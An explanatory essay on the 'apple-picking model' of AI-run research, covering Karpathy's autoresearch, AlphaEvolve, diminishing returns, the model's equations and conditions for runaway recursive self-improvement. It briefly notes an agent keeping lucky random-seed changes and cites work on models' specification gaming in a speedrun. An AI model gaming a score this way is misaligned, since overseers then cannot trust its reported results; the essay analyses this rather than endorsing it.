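# The apple-picking model of AI research: fast early gains, then fewer new ideas

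## The observation behind the model: agents improve code quickly, then stall

The apple-picking model is a small mathematical model of how much AI systems achieve when they do research by themselves. In the model, they find improvements quickly and cheaply at first, then run out of the ones within their ability, much as a short robot in an orchard would strip the lower branches and leave the upper ones full. Cunningham and Shetty set out the model in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* on 7 April 2026. Both work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. They were trying to make sense of a series of experiments from the previous year, of which Andrej Karpathy's drew the most attention.

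### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, maintains nanochat, a compact program for training a small language model from scratch. At each of many small training steps, the program shows the model some text and measures how badly the model predicted it. A rule called the optimizer then uses this error to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Before training starts, someone has to choose many settings, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is. Finding good values for them is tedious, because the only sure way to judge a value is to train a model with it.

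In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, which hands that work to an AI agent, a language model that runs in a loop, writing code, launching experiments and choosing its next step without a person directing each one. Karpathy explains in *autoresearch* (2026) that only three files matter. The first prepares the data and does the scoring, and the agent may not change it. The agent may change anything in the second, which holds the model, the optimizer and the training procedure. The third is a page of plain-English instructions and is the only file the human edits.

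The agent changes the training file and trains a model for five minutes on a single graphics processor. Then it checks the validation loss, which is the model's average prediction error on text it wasn't trained on. If the loss fell, the agent keeps the change and starts the next experiment from there; otherwise it discards the change. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night. Because every experiment gets the same five minutes, a change that slows down each training step has to help the model learn enough from each step to make up for taking fewer of them.

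The instructions, tools and memory files around a model make up its harness, which matters a good deal. The newsletter Latent Space describes one user's comparison in which Claude Opus 4.6 kept going for more than 12 hours and 118 experiments, while GPT-5.4 failed to follow the instruction to loop forever. Karpathy complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could not run autoresearch properly at the time. So an agent that stops making progress may have just stopped running experiments rather than run out of ideas.

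Early gains came fast. In one overnight run, VentureBeat reported, the agent completed 126 experiments and lowered validation loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. Karpathy then left a private version running for two days on a 12-layer model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. He applied those 20 to a 24-layer model and entered it on nanochat's public leaderboard, which records how long eight high-end processors need to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of 22 tests. The time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, even though Karpathy had thought the code was already well tuned.

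Most of the changes that worked were corrections. Dominguez (2026), in *Karpathy Let an AI Agent Tune His Code for 2 Days*, lists several:

- The model's attention, the mechanism that decides which earlier words bear on the next one, was spreading itself too thinly for want of a multiplier.
- One set of weights, the value embeddings, had no regularization, meaning nothing restrained them from fitting the training text too closely. Karpathy's comment on this was "oops".
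- The limits on how far back some layers could look were too conservative, and Karpathy had forgotten to tune them.
- AdamW, a widely used optimizer, had poor values for the settings that control how it averages over past steps.
- The schedule for shrinking the weights during training, and the way the program set their starting values, both needed adjusting.

A competent researcher with enough patience could have found any of these adjustments. In remarks that Cunningham and Shetty quote, Karpathy called them "real" but not yet novel or ground-breaking research, and said that the agents felt "cagey" on open-ended ideas. Researchers in this debate often call such improvements shallow because they apply or tune known techniques, while a deep improvement needs a new or non-obvious idea.

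The record just before the agent's came mostly from switching to a different set of training text, which a nanochat user had discovered. That record cut the time by 27%, from about 2.76 hours to 2.02, more than twice the reduction from the agent's 20 changes combined. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because in the public version of autoresearch the data are in the file it may not edit. But this also means that the loop, as Karpathy designed it, could not have found some of the bigger gains.

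### How much of the gain was real

Cunningham and Shetty note that the agent kept some changes to the random seed. The seed fixes the random values from which training starts, so two runs that differ only in their seeds end up with slightly different scores, a variation called seed noise. A lucky seed lowers the measured loss without improving the method.

Similar noise is noticeable on nanochat. Before adding the agent's changes, Karpathy trained the same model seven times with the same command. The scores on the test battery ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three fell short of the GPT-2 mark of 0.2565. An agent that tries 700 changes and keeps whatever looks better will keep some that looked better only by chance. VentureBeat reported that one user raised a related worry with Karpathy, that running so many experiments against one validation set might "spoil" it, leaving a model tuned to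 the quirks of that particular text.

The combined gain from the 20 changes is probably not a fluke. Karpathy trained the improved model five times, and its average score of 0.2690 was higher than the best of the earlier seven runs, with less training. The changes had also carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one, which flukes generally would not do. It is much less clear how much each change contributed.

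*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that critics also saw Karpathy's approach as a rediscovery of AutoML, a family of methods that have searched automatically for good model designs and settings for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from its earlier experiments. But he conceded on Hacker News that, without more specific instructions, the agent does seem to fall back on something like hyperparameter tuning.

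For a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for inspiration in modded-nanogpt, the code behind the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The training time fell again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. This time the agent wrote new pieces of architecture as well as tuning old ones, and Karpathy named two that helped, a "smear gate" and a "backout" connection. People had come up with both ideas already, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists them among the contest's earlier improvements.

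The evidence for quick early gains is good, but the evidence for a plateau, where more effort brings little or no further gain, is thinner. Kahn writes that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, got a 19% improvement on an internal model from 37 experiments in one night. VentureBeat describes an autoresearch run that a user left going overnight on a Mac Mini, in which seven of 35 experiments (20%) succeeded. In Karpathy's two-day run, the agent kept only about 3% of its changes. A lower rate in the longer run is what one would expect if the easy improvements go first, but the two runs used very different machines, so the comparison is weak evidence.

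The second round is hard to classify because progress continued, but only after a person pointed the agent to a new source of ideas. Agents in general could still improve nanochat. In June 2026, *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* (CLS, 2026) announced that the agent system at Recursive, an AI company, had set new records on both nanochat and the nanoGPT speedrun. This result fits the apple-picking model if a better system can find ideas that weaker ones miss, but it fits equally well with the view that agents simply keep improving things.

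### AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover

Google's AlphaEvolve, from June 2025, is an earlier system of the same kind as Autoresearch. It uses Google's Gemini models to write variants of a program, scores them automatically and builds on the best. According to Cunningham and Shetty, Google's researchers reported a 23% speedup of an important kernel in Gemini's training. (A kernel is a short program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor, so a 23% faster kernel speeds up the whole training run by much less than 23%.) AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

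TTT-Discover, from January 2026, uses test-time training (TTT): the language model keeps learning while it works on a problem, so its weights adapt to that problem. It sped up TriMul, a kernel in the protein-structure program AlphaFold, beating the best human versions by more than 15%. The engineers who had set the task reviewed the code, called it legitimate, and described its strategy as "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The main difference was that it merged complicated operations that most human entries had left separate.

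In both cases the agents beat strong human work on problems that people cared about, so they can do more than tidy up neglected code. Calling the TriMul result "shallow" risks understating it, because doing a known thing better than every expert who has tried it is valuable even if it adds little to the stock of ideas. But we can't tell from either result what another month of running would have brought, which is the main question for the apple-picking model.

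Cunningham and Shetty rely here on several 2025 benchmarks in which agents had to make existing software run faster. The benchmark developers found surface-level speedups but no algorithmic innovations. One of the largest gains, a program that ran 142 times faster, came from replacing plain Python code with calls to a standard linear algebra library. The benchmarks tested 2025 models, and such findings quickly become outdated.

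### Ideas were already getting harder to find

People also pick the easy improvements first, so this pattern may not be peculiar to AI. Economists have studied the effect for decades, usually starting from Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Jones proposed that the growth rate of ideas depends on research effort multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the stock of ideas grows. Cunningham and Shetty call that factor "fishing out", by analogy with a pond where the next fish takes longer to catch the more people have taken.

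Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) quantified this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Their best-known case is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Yet the doubling in chips continued because firms hired more researchers as each one achieved less. Diminishing returns of this sort make progress more expensive, but anyone who pays for more research still gets more progress.

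### Where agents are supposed to differ

Cunningham and Shetty make a stronger claim, that agents' returns diminish faster than people's and agents' total gains approach a limit. In their mathematical model, a person can in principle find any remaining improvement, and each further unit of human effort finds the same fraction of those left. An agent searches faster and more cheaply but can find only improvements below a certain height, which is its reach. Once those have been found, more agent effort brings no further improvement.

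A drawing of the model shows a human and a robot, each at an apple tree. Both have picked four apples, but the robot has taken all of its apples from the bottom and cannot reach the rest. The human has picked from all over the tree and can continue. Most earlier models of AI-assisted research sum up the state of knowledge in a single number, so they would represent the two trees identically.

If agents were simply cheap researchers, with the same diminishing returns as people, a laboratory could make more progress by running more of them. In the apple-picking model, a second agent mostly searches where the first has already found the available ideas. As the two put it, "You can't get two weeks labor by running an agent twice." To get further, the laboratory needs a better model, a better harness, or people.

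Both views imply that progress slows, so a slowing curve alone can't distinguish them. Researchers would need to compare agents and people on the same problem, from the same starting point, for long enough that the agents would level off if they were going to. Karpathy's experiment had no human working under the same rules. METR (2026) recommends public challenges like the nanoGPT speedrun partly because they let researchers compare agents' contributions with human progress over time.

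Cunningham and Shetty open with four people who had already said that AI was contributing to research but picking only low-hanging fruit. Karpathy is one. The mathematician Terence Tao had made a similar remark about open problems in mathematics. Nathan Lambert is another. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that adding more computing power and more agents to a problem brings more "loss and repetition", so he expects progress to look closer to a straight line than to an exponential.

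The fourth, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, tentatively guessed that on one task an AI had made as much progress as a strong human professional would make in between a few days and a bit over a week. Cunningham and Shetty cite this guess for their own estimate that agents, as of March 2026, could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about one week of professional work. Elsewhere in the same essay, they estimate around a month, based on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence.

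## The model and its equations

Saying that an agent is worth a week or a month of professional work requires converting the agent's progress into human effort. Cunningham and Shetty do this with a single equation. They treat a research problem, such as making a training program run faster, as a tree with a fixed number of possible improvements on it. Each improvement hangs at a height between 0 and 1, and in the simplest case the improvements are spread evenly from bottom to top. The agent's reach is λ (the Greek letter lambda). With an even spread, an agent with a λ of 0.4 can find only the lowest 40% of the improvements, while people can find them all.

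Progress then depends on spending. Let x_H stand for spending on people and x_A for spending on agents, both in the same unit, say thousands of dollars. Let r_H and r_A stand for the rates at which people and agents find improvements that nobody has found yet. The share of improvements still on the tree is:

share remaining = λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

The part beginning with λ covers the improvements within the agent's reach. People and agents both search there, so both kinds of spending shrink it. The part beginning with (1 − λ) covers the improvements beyond the agent's reach, which only human spending reduces. The exponentials come from assuming that a unit of spending always finds the same fraction of what is left. If r_H is 0.1, one unit of human spending finds about 9.5% of the remaining improvements.

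### A worked example

Suppose λ = 0.4, r_H = 0.1 and r_A = 1. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates of any real agent. For the same money, the agent searches ten times as fast as people do, but only in the lower 40% of the tree.

| Units spent | Share left if only the agent works | Share left if only people work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.747 | 0.905 |
| 3 | 0.620 | 0.741 |
| 6 | 0.601 | 0.549 |
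| 10 | 0.600 | 0.368 |

The agent is well ahead at first. People catch up at about 5.07 units and keep improving, while the agent never gets below 0.6. Cunningham and Shetty compare this to the tortoise and the hare, and see roughly the same pair of curves in an earlier benchmark, *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025). *RE-Bench* compared agents' attempts at seven machine-learning research tasks with 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. Agents did better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones.

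The agent's curve flattens because its ability ends at λ. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that this is broadly realistic because agents can either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all, with relatively few tasks in between.

Real progress curves match the apple-picking model only in part. METR (2026) ran agents on the nanoGPT speedrun in July and described their progress as typically L-shaped, as the model predicts. But it also found that the gains of newer AI systems grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget brought a similar gain, even when budgets reached thousands of dollars. In the worked example, doubling the agent's budget from 6 units to 12 gains only 0.001. An agent whose rate of discovery fell gradually with height, instead of dropping to zero at one point, would match METR's curves better.

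Where a plateau appears can also depend on the test conditions. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models from several generations much larger budgets than usual. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) raised scores by about 12 percentage points on a small set of hard mathematics problems. Nearly doubling an already large budget on a set of software repairs raised scores by 0.3 points. The researchers warn that a time limit or a cap on the number of turns may cause an apparent plateau. A measured λ therefore describes a model together with its harness and test conditions.

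### Why a second agent adds so little

In the example, an agent with 3 units to spend finds 0.380 of the improvements, while people with the same money would find 0.259. A second, identical agent with another 3 units finds only 0.019 more, because the first has already found 95% of what either could reach. Another 3 units of human work would find a further 0.192. After 6 units, the two agents have therefore found less in total (0.399) than people would have (0.451).

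*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* gives an example of agents finding the same improvement repeatedly. In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, contestants train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as they can. Every run of two models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, shortened the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, and most of both models' gains came from this sort of tuning. More runs of the same models would probably have shortened the schedule again in the same way.

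Separate attempts do help with some kinds of work. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among several attempts worked best on question-answering tests and worst on tasks where the agent acts in a computer environment that keeps its state from one step to the next. Improving a training program is much more like the second kind of task.

### When to switch from agents to people

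A laboratory with a limited budget should spend each additional amount on whichever will find more improvements with it, agents or people. Per unit of additional spending, agents find improvements at the rate λ·r_A·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A), which is r_A times the improvements left within their reach. People find them at r_H times all the improvements left. On an untouched tree these rates are 0.4 for agents and 0.1 for people, so the laboratory should start with agents.

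The agent's rate falls quickly, and the time to switch comes when the two are equal. The factor e^(−r_H·x_H) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

λ·r_A·e^(−r_A·x_A) = r_H·[λe^(−r_A·x_A) + 1 − λ]

Solving for x_A gives the amount to spend on agents before switching:

x̄_A = (1/r_A)·ln[λ(r_A − r_H)/((1 − λ)r_H)]

In the example this is ln 6, or 1.79 units. At that point two-thirds of the improvements remain, and spending a little more on either agents or people would yield equally many. The agent still has a sixth of its reachable improvements to find, but beyond that point people would find more for the same money. The formula applies only if λ·r_A is greater than r_H. Otherwise agents find fewer improvements than people for the same money from the start.

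The formula no longer includes human spending, so the amount to spend on agents does not depend on the total budget. With 10 units, the laboratory would spend 1.79 on the agent and 8.21 on people, and 0.293 of the improvements would remain. People working alone would need about 12.3 units to reach the same result, so using the agent saves about 2.3 units.

Cunningham concludes that a laboratory's spending on agents may be a poor guide to their value. In this example, the agent gets 18% of the budget and finds 47% of the improvements found. The 47% overstates the agent's contribution, because people would have found many of the same improvements without it. With the whole budget, people alone would have found 63% of all available improvements, compared with 71% with the agent's help.

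### The most an agent can be worth

Both parts of the equation contain e^(−r_H·x_H), so it can be taken outside:

share remaining = e^(−r_H·x_H) × [1 − λ + λe^(−r_A·x_A)]

Human work now appears only in the left-hand factor and agent work only in the brackets. However much anyone spends on the agent, the brackets can't fall below 1 − λ, which is 0.6 in the example. A laboratory could get the same reduction by spending −ln(1 − λ)/r_H, or 5.1 units, on people, so the agent can't be worth more than that.

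The limit doesn't depend on how much people did beforehand. On an untouched tree, the agent can remove 0.4 of the improvements. If people have already spent 10 units and left 0.368 of the original improvements, the agent can remove only 0.147. But people would also find fewer improvements per unit by then, and the two effects cancel exactly. The agent that starts later still ends with a better result, because only 0.221 of the original improvements remain, compared with 0.6 for the agent that starts on an untouched tree.

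Research has no obvious last discovery, unlike a tree with a fixed number of apples, so Cunningham and Shetty link their equation to Jones's model of economic growth. They define the stock of ideas as A = [ln(1/share remaining)]^(1/β), where a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If only people work, this becomes A = (r_H·x_H)^(1/β), which grows without limit as spending rises, whereas if only an agent works, A approaches a ceiling of [−ln(1 − λ)]^(1/β). The difference between people and agents therefore remains even if research never runs out of ideas.

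### What a better agent changes

A new agent could be cheaper, more capable or both. The table compares the original agent with one that searches twice as fast and one that reaches higher.

| | Original (λ = 0.4, r_A = 1) | Faster (λ = 0.4, r_A = 2) | Higher reach (λ = 0.6, r_A = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest share it can leave | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Units to spend before switching to people | 1.79 | 1.27 | 2.60 |
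| Human spending saved, after paying for the agent | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Most it can be worth in human spending | 5.1 | 5.1 | 9.2 |

Speed saves money but doesn't raise the ceiling. The evidence suggests that newer models have mostly improved in other ways. McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations on six benchmarks and found that the newer models could solve more tasks on all six, and that the additional tasks were often the harder ones. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. The newer models also succeeded more often on tasks within their ability, which would count as a higher r_A in the apple-picking model because fewer attempts are wasted. These benchmarks consist of separate problems with known answers, so they are only a rough guide to how far agents can get on a research problem. The CIFAR-10 contest is closer to a research problem, and in it the newer model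 Fable introduced new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly tuned existing ones.

A new agent often gets a problem that its predecessor has already worked on. If the old agent has cleared everything up to 0.4, the new one can add only the improvements between 0.4 and 0.6, which are worth 4.1 units of human spending instead of 9.2. When people take over again, each unit of human spending still finds 9.5% of what is left, the same as before either agent arrived. The model therefore predicts a jump with each new agent but no lasting rise in the rate of progress. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to blur together in real data, partly because companies often release models and update harnesses.

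The ceiling rises steeply as λ approaches 1. An agent with a λ of 0.9 could be worth up to 23 units, and one with a λ of 0.99 up to 46. At λ = 1 there is no ceiling, and an agent that is also cheaper than people would replace them. In a separate version of the model, λ grows as agents improve AI.

### Why earlier agents shorten a time horizon

Researchers often describe an agent's ability by the length of human work it can match. The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Cunningham and Shetty loosely connect this horizon to the point where their two curves cross, and METR has since turned the crossing point into a measure called the expenditure horizon.

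In the example, the agent's horizon on an untouched tree is 5.07 units. Any amount of human work leaves it unchanged, because human work lowers both curves in the same proportion. Earlier work by an identical agent shortens the horizon, even though the agent itself is the same. The horizon falls to about 3.2 after half a unit of such work and about 1.8 after one unit. It reaches zero after 1.79 units, the switching point, because people are then at least as productive per unit from the start.

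A short horizon on a popular problem might mean that the agent is weak, or that other agents had already found the easy improvements. METR lists this ambiguity among the limitations of its measure. The older time horizon is less affected because it is based on many separate tasks, each of which the model starts from scratch.

The starting point may also help to explain the gap between Cunningham and Shetty's two estimates for March 2026, a week and a month, which they don't reconcile. The one-week estimate rests on Greenblatt's guess, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, about something already well optimized. Greenblatt thought that poor choice of ideas was the agent's main limitation, and the agent seemed to spend most of its time on tweaks. On two large software projects with results that were easy to check, Greenblatt's agents did what looked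 like three to twelve months of useful work. Results vary so much between tasks that a single figure for what agents are worth isn't very informative.

Both figures are also old. In September, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

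### Do people search the whole tree evenly?

Earlier human work cancels out of an agent's worth only if people search all heights at the same rate. But people may well take the easy improvements first. Suppose they find low improvements at a rate of 0.2 and high ones at 0.05. After 10 units of human work, 13% of the remaining improvements would be within the agent's reach, down from 40% at the start. An agent would then be worth much less on a mature problem than on a new one.

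The speedrun gives some reason to think this happens. METR estimated that ideas invented for the contest took people roughly eight times as much effort per 1% speedup as ideas copied from elsewhere, and the early records relied mostly on existing techniques. The figure is rough because it rests largely on a language model's estimates of how long each contribution took. However, the effort needed for each further 1% speedup stayed surprisingly steady as people cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half, which fits the apple-picking model's smooth human curve.

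Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that people can direct their attention, and say it isn't clear whether this would change the implications much. It could change the main one, because people in the model keep searching the lower branches even after an agent has stripped them. If they could skip the lower 40% and put all their effort into the upper 60%, they might find the remaining improvements about 1.67 times as fast (1 divided by 0.6). The agent would then have caused a lasting rise in the rate of progress as well as a jump. The size of this effect depends on whether researchers can tell in advance which ideas an agent would have found, and on how much time they still spend on those ideas.

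### Do discoveries open up new ones?

The number of apples in the model is fixed, but in real research a new idea usually needs tuning and often suggests further ideas. For example, the speedrun's U-Net skip connections, which pass information directly between distant layers of the network, came from a 2015 computer vision design. They cut training time by 8% in November 2024, and later records built on them. Each such discovery could give agents new work that they are able to do.

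Cunningham and Shetty say plainly that they assume this doesn't happen, and the assumption matters a good deal for their forecast. If every 100 high improvements that people found opened up 20 low ones, agents could add about 20 improvements each time, for as long as people kept making discoveries. Agents still couldn't advance on their own, but progress would be permanently faster.

Cunningham and Shetty also offer a richer picture, in which a researcher looks for high ground in a hilly landscape. Each point is a possible version of a program, and better versions are higher. Two programs can be equally good while one is near the top of a small hill and the other is at the foot of a large one, so a program's quality doesn't determine how much it can still improve. They conjecture that agents are good at climbing the hill they are on and worse at finding distant hills. The apple tree is the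 special case in which each improvement can be made separately and its value doesn't depend on the others.

This picture explains why an agent might stall. Unlike the simpler model, it also allows for a person finding a new hill for the agent to climb. In Karpathy's second autoresearch round, the agent made further gains after Karpathy pointed it to the speedrun's code, which looks more like climbing a new hill than picking from a fixed tree.

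### Is the model circular?

Cunningham and Shetty define a low-hanging improvement as one that an agent can find. The claim that agents find only low-hanging improvements is therefore true by definition, and no experiment could disprove it. An agent that stalls is taken to have found all the low-hanging improvements, but if it then makes a remarkable discovery, that counts as low-hanging too.

But the equation does make testable predictions. A second run of the same agent should add far less than the first. Earlier work by agents should reduce an agent's value relative to people, but earlier work by people should not. Researchers can test these predictions without deciding which ideas are deep. They could also estimate λ and r_A from the early part of a run and check whether the plateau comes where the equation predicts.

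Another approach is to judge the depth of an idea separately from who found it. Shetty did this for METR in April 2026, sorting 77 speedrun records on a scale from shallow to breakthrough. All four records credited to AI systems were shallow or moderate, but so were many recent human ones. Shetty concluded that four cases were too few to tell whether agents' ideas were shallower than people's.

A model that could predict which problems suit agents would be even more useful. Cunningham and Shetty offer some initial predictions. They expect agents to do relatively badly at pre-training, the initial and most expensive stage of training a large model, because testing a change at full scale is slow and costly. They expect agents to do better at improving prompts and harnesses, where testing is cheap.

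Ease of testing can't be the whole explanation. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply by August, while seven public series on optimization showed no clear acceleration. Those series included contests with quick, automatic scoring, such as the nanoGPT speedrun. Cunningham and Nate Rush, who wrote the note, called this a puzzle. Their possible explanations include heavier spending on the search for vulnerabilities and secrecy about improvements inside AI companies. Saying that vulnerabilities have more low branches would only restate the result unless there were some independent measure of the branches.

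### Do agents also speed people up?

People in the model work at the same rate whether or not they have AI tools. Cunningham and Shetty recognise that AI both assists researchers and replaces them, but they model only the replacement. They expect replacement to matter more in the long run but aren't sure which effect matters more now.

The omission is serious because making researchers faster would have a lasting effect. If AI tools doubled r_H to 0.2, each unit of human spending would yield 18% of the remaining improvements instead of 9.5%, for as long as people kept working. An autonomous agent's maximum value would fall by half, to about 2.6 units, because the human work it replaced would be cheaper.

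Measuring the speedup is hard. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to make a training script run faster with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Since both groups had an AI model, this measures the gain from a better model rather than from having one at all.

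In an earlier comparison of work with and without AI, METR (2026) reported in February that developers were probably getting more help from AI than before, but that its data were unreliable because more of them now refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Thomas Kwa estimated the effect indirectly, as summarized in METR's *Notes*. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied that coding agents had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Even a much smaller effect would contradict the model's prediction that AI leaves the human rate of progress unchanged.

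### What do experiments cost?

Cunningham and Shetty treat progress as depending only on thinking, but they note that AI research also needs scarce computing power for experiments. In a later note for METR (2026) on measuring agents' abilities, Cunningham recommends that spending ideally include every cost, including experiments.

Including the cost of experiments can greatly lower an agent's rate. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments accounted for roughly 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Suppose the r_A of 1 in the worked example counted only the cost of the agent's thinking, and experiments made up 80% of the total cost. The true r_A would then be 0.2, and λ·r_A would be 0.08. This is below the human rate of 0.1, so a laboratory would do better not to use the agent at all.

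That calculation assumes that people's own experiments cost little. Two leading speedrun contributors told METR that they had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. METR attributed much of the agents' cost to an inefficient harness. It expected a better harness to make the runs cheaper but thought it unlikely to increase the largest speedup the agents could find. In the model, such a harness would raise r_A and leave λ unchanged.

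At a large AI company, agents and people may also compete for the same processors, so running more agents would slow the people down. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from 2014–2024 data on four leading AI laboratories. In July 2026, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote for METR that limits on computing power and experiments might cut short an acceleration in AI progress, but that the evidence for such limits was not overwhelming.

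## What the model predicts when AI improves AI

When agents work on AI itself, the improvements they find can be used in the next agent. Cunningham and Shetty therefore add a second version of their model, in which the agent's reach grows over time. In their apple-picking analogy, the robot eats the apples it picks and gets taller. They present this version as a proof of concept and have not fitted it to data.

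Time runs in generations of AI models. In each generation the agents pick every improvement within their reach, λ, because a laboratory would presumably keep paying for their work until they found little more. People work on the improvements above that height, and h stands for the share of those that they have picked so far. If F(λ) is the share of all improvements that hang below λ, then:

total picked = F(λ) + h·[1 − F(λ)]

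next generation's reach = β·(total picked − minimum)

The minimum is the progress that people must make before anyone can build a useful agent, and β is the reach that each further improvement adds. Until total progress passes the minimum, only people make progress, and they make less in each generation as they use up the ideas available to them.

### When each gain brings a larger one

Suppose the agent's reach rises by 0.10. The number of improvements this exposes depends on how densely they hang at that height, written f(λ). With an even spread the density is 1, so the agent can now search another 10% of the tree. People have already picked a share h of that stretch, which leaves 0.10·(1 − h)·f(λ) for the agent to find, and each of those adds β to the next generation's reach. Every gain in reach is therefore the previous gain multiplied by:

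β·(1 − h)·f(λ)

If this factor is above 1, each generation improves its successor by more than its predecessor improved it, with no further human work. Cunningham and Shetty give the condition as βf(λ) > 1 for the case where h is zero. Human work above the agent's reach makes the condition harder to meet. With an even spread and a β of 2, the factor is 2 on an untouched tree, 1.2 once people have picked 40% of the upper branches, and 0.8 once they have picked 60%.

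The table follows two agents that start with a reach of 0.4 and gain 0.10 in the first generation.

| Generation | Gain (factor 0.8) | Reach | Gain (factor 1.2) | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.580 | 0.120 | 0.620 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.644 | 0.144 | 0.764 |
| 4 | 0.051 | 0.695 | 0.173 | 0.937 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.736 | 0.207 | 1.144 |

With a factor of 0.8, the gains add up to 0.10/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5, so the agent's reach approaches 0.9 and never matches people's. With a factor of 1.2, the agent's reach exceeds people's in the fifth generation. After that, the agent needs improvements that no person could have found, and if the tree has none, the agent stops improving too.

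Even the weaker loop turns an initial gain of 0.10 into a total gain of 0.50. If people supplied the first 0.10, AI would contribute four-fifths of the total, and progress would still eventually stop without more human work. A laboratory therefore can't conclude that its progress is self-sustaining just because AI does most of the research.

Cunningham and Shetty also state the condition in terms of METR's time horizon. Progress would be explosive if each doubling of an agent's horizon improved its research enough to cause more than one doubling in the next generation. The apple-picking model therefore allows for runaway progress. It predicts a jump with each generation, and the factor determines whether the jumps grow or shrink.

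### Why the factor can change

Improvements can be denser at some heights than at others. Suppose 90% of them hang below 0.6, so that the density is 1.5 in the lower part and 0.25 in the upper part. If β is 1 and h is zero, an agent's gains would grow by half each generation until the agent reached 0.6, then shrink by three-quarters each generation. Someone who saw only the first few generations would think an explosion had begun.

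*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls such an episode a "growth spurt" and gives two reasons to expect one. First, AI may improve only some parts of the training process. If two parts each make up half the cost and agents make one of them free, the total cost only halves, and further progress depends on the other part. Second, some parts have little room for improvement. A kernel that already uses a processor at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed.

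β may be small for a different reason. An agent that makes training cheaper has improved AI, but the next agent may not be much better at research as a result. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimizing code with a clear score, from broad ones that matter for the whole economy. They consider it plausible that narrow abilities will accelerate first, and that agents good at concrete algorithmic gains will remain worse at major breakthroughs. Progress on narrow tasks could still spill over, for example if an agent that was chasing a benchmark score discovered a way for models to learn from far less data.

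Nobody has measured β or f(λ), so estimates of whether AI progress could run away have to come from older models of growth. Cunningham and Shetty sort these models into two families.

### AI as a multiplier of human researchers

In one family of models, AI speeds people up by taking over some research tasks while they do the rest. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out this approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) and derived conditions under which this automation could make growth accelerate or even explode.

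In Thomas Kwa's version, from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), AI does a share s of the tasks so fast that they never hold anyone up, so people can put all their time into the rest. This multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − s). Kwa guessed that s was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which gives a multiplier between 1.33 and 2. At 99% automation, the multiplier would be 100.

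Research also needs computing power, so progress speeds up by less than the rise in labour. Kwa accounts for this by raising labour to a power well below 1. With an exponent of 0.25, which is within the range Kwa considered, a hundredfold rise in effective labour makes research about 3.2 times as productive. Growth in computing power increases output further, and in most of Kwa's simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035.

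Kwa chose several pessimistic assumptions, including that AI never automates the last few tasks and never develops better research judgement than people. Still, the median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. But the inputs are mostly educated guesses, and Kwa, who built the model in about 15 hours, puts little weight on the exact date.

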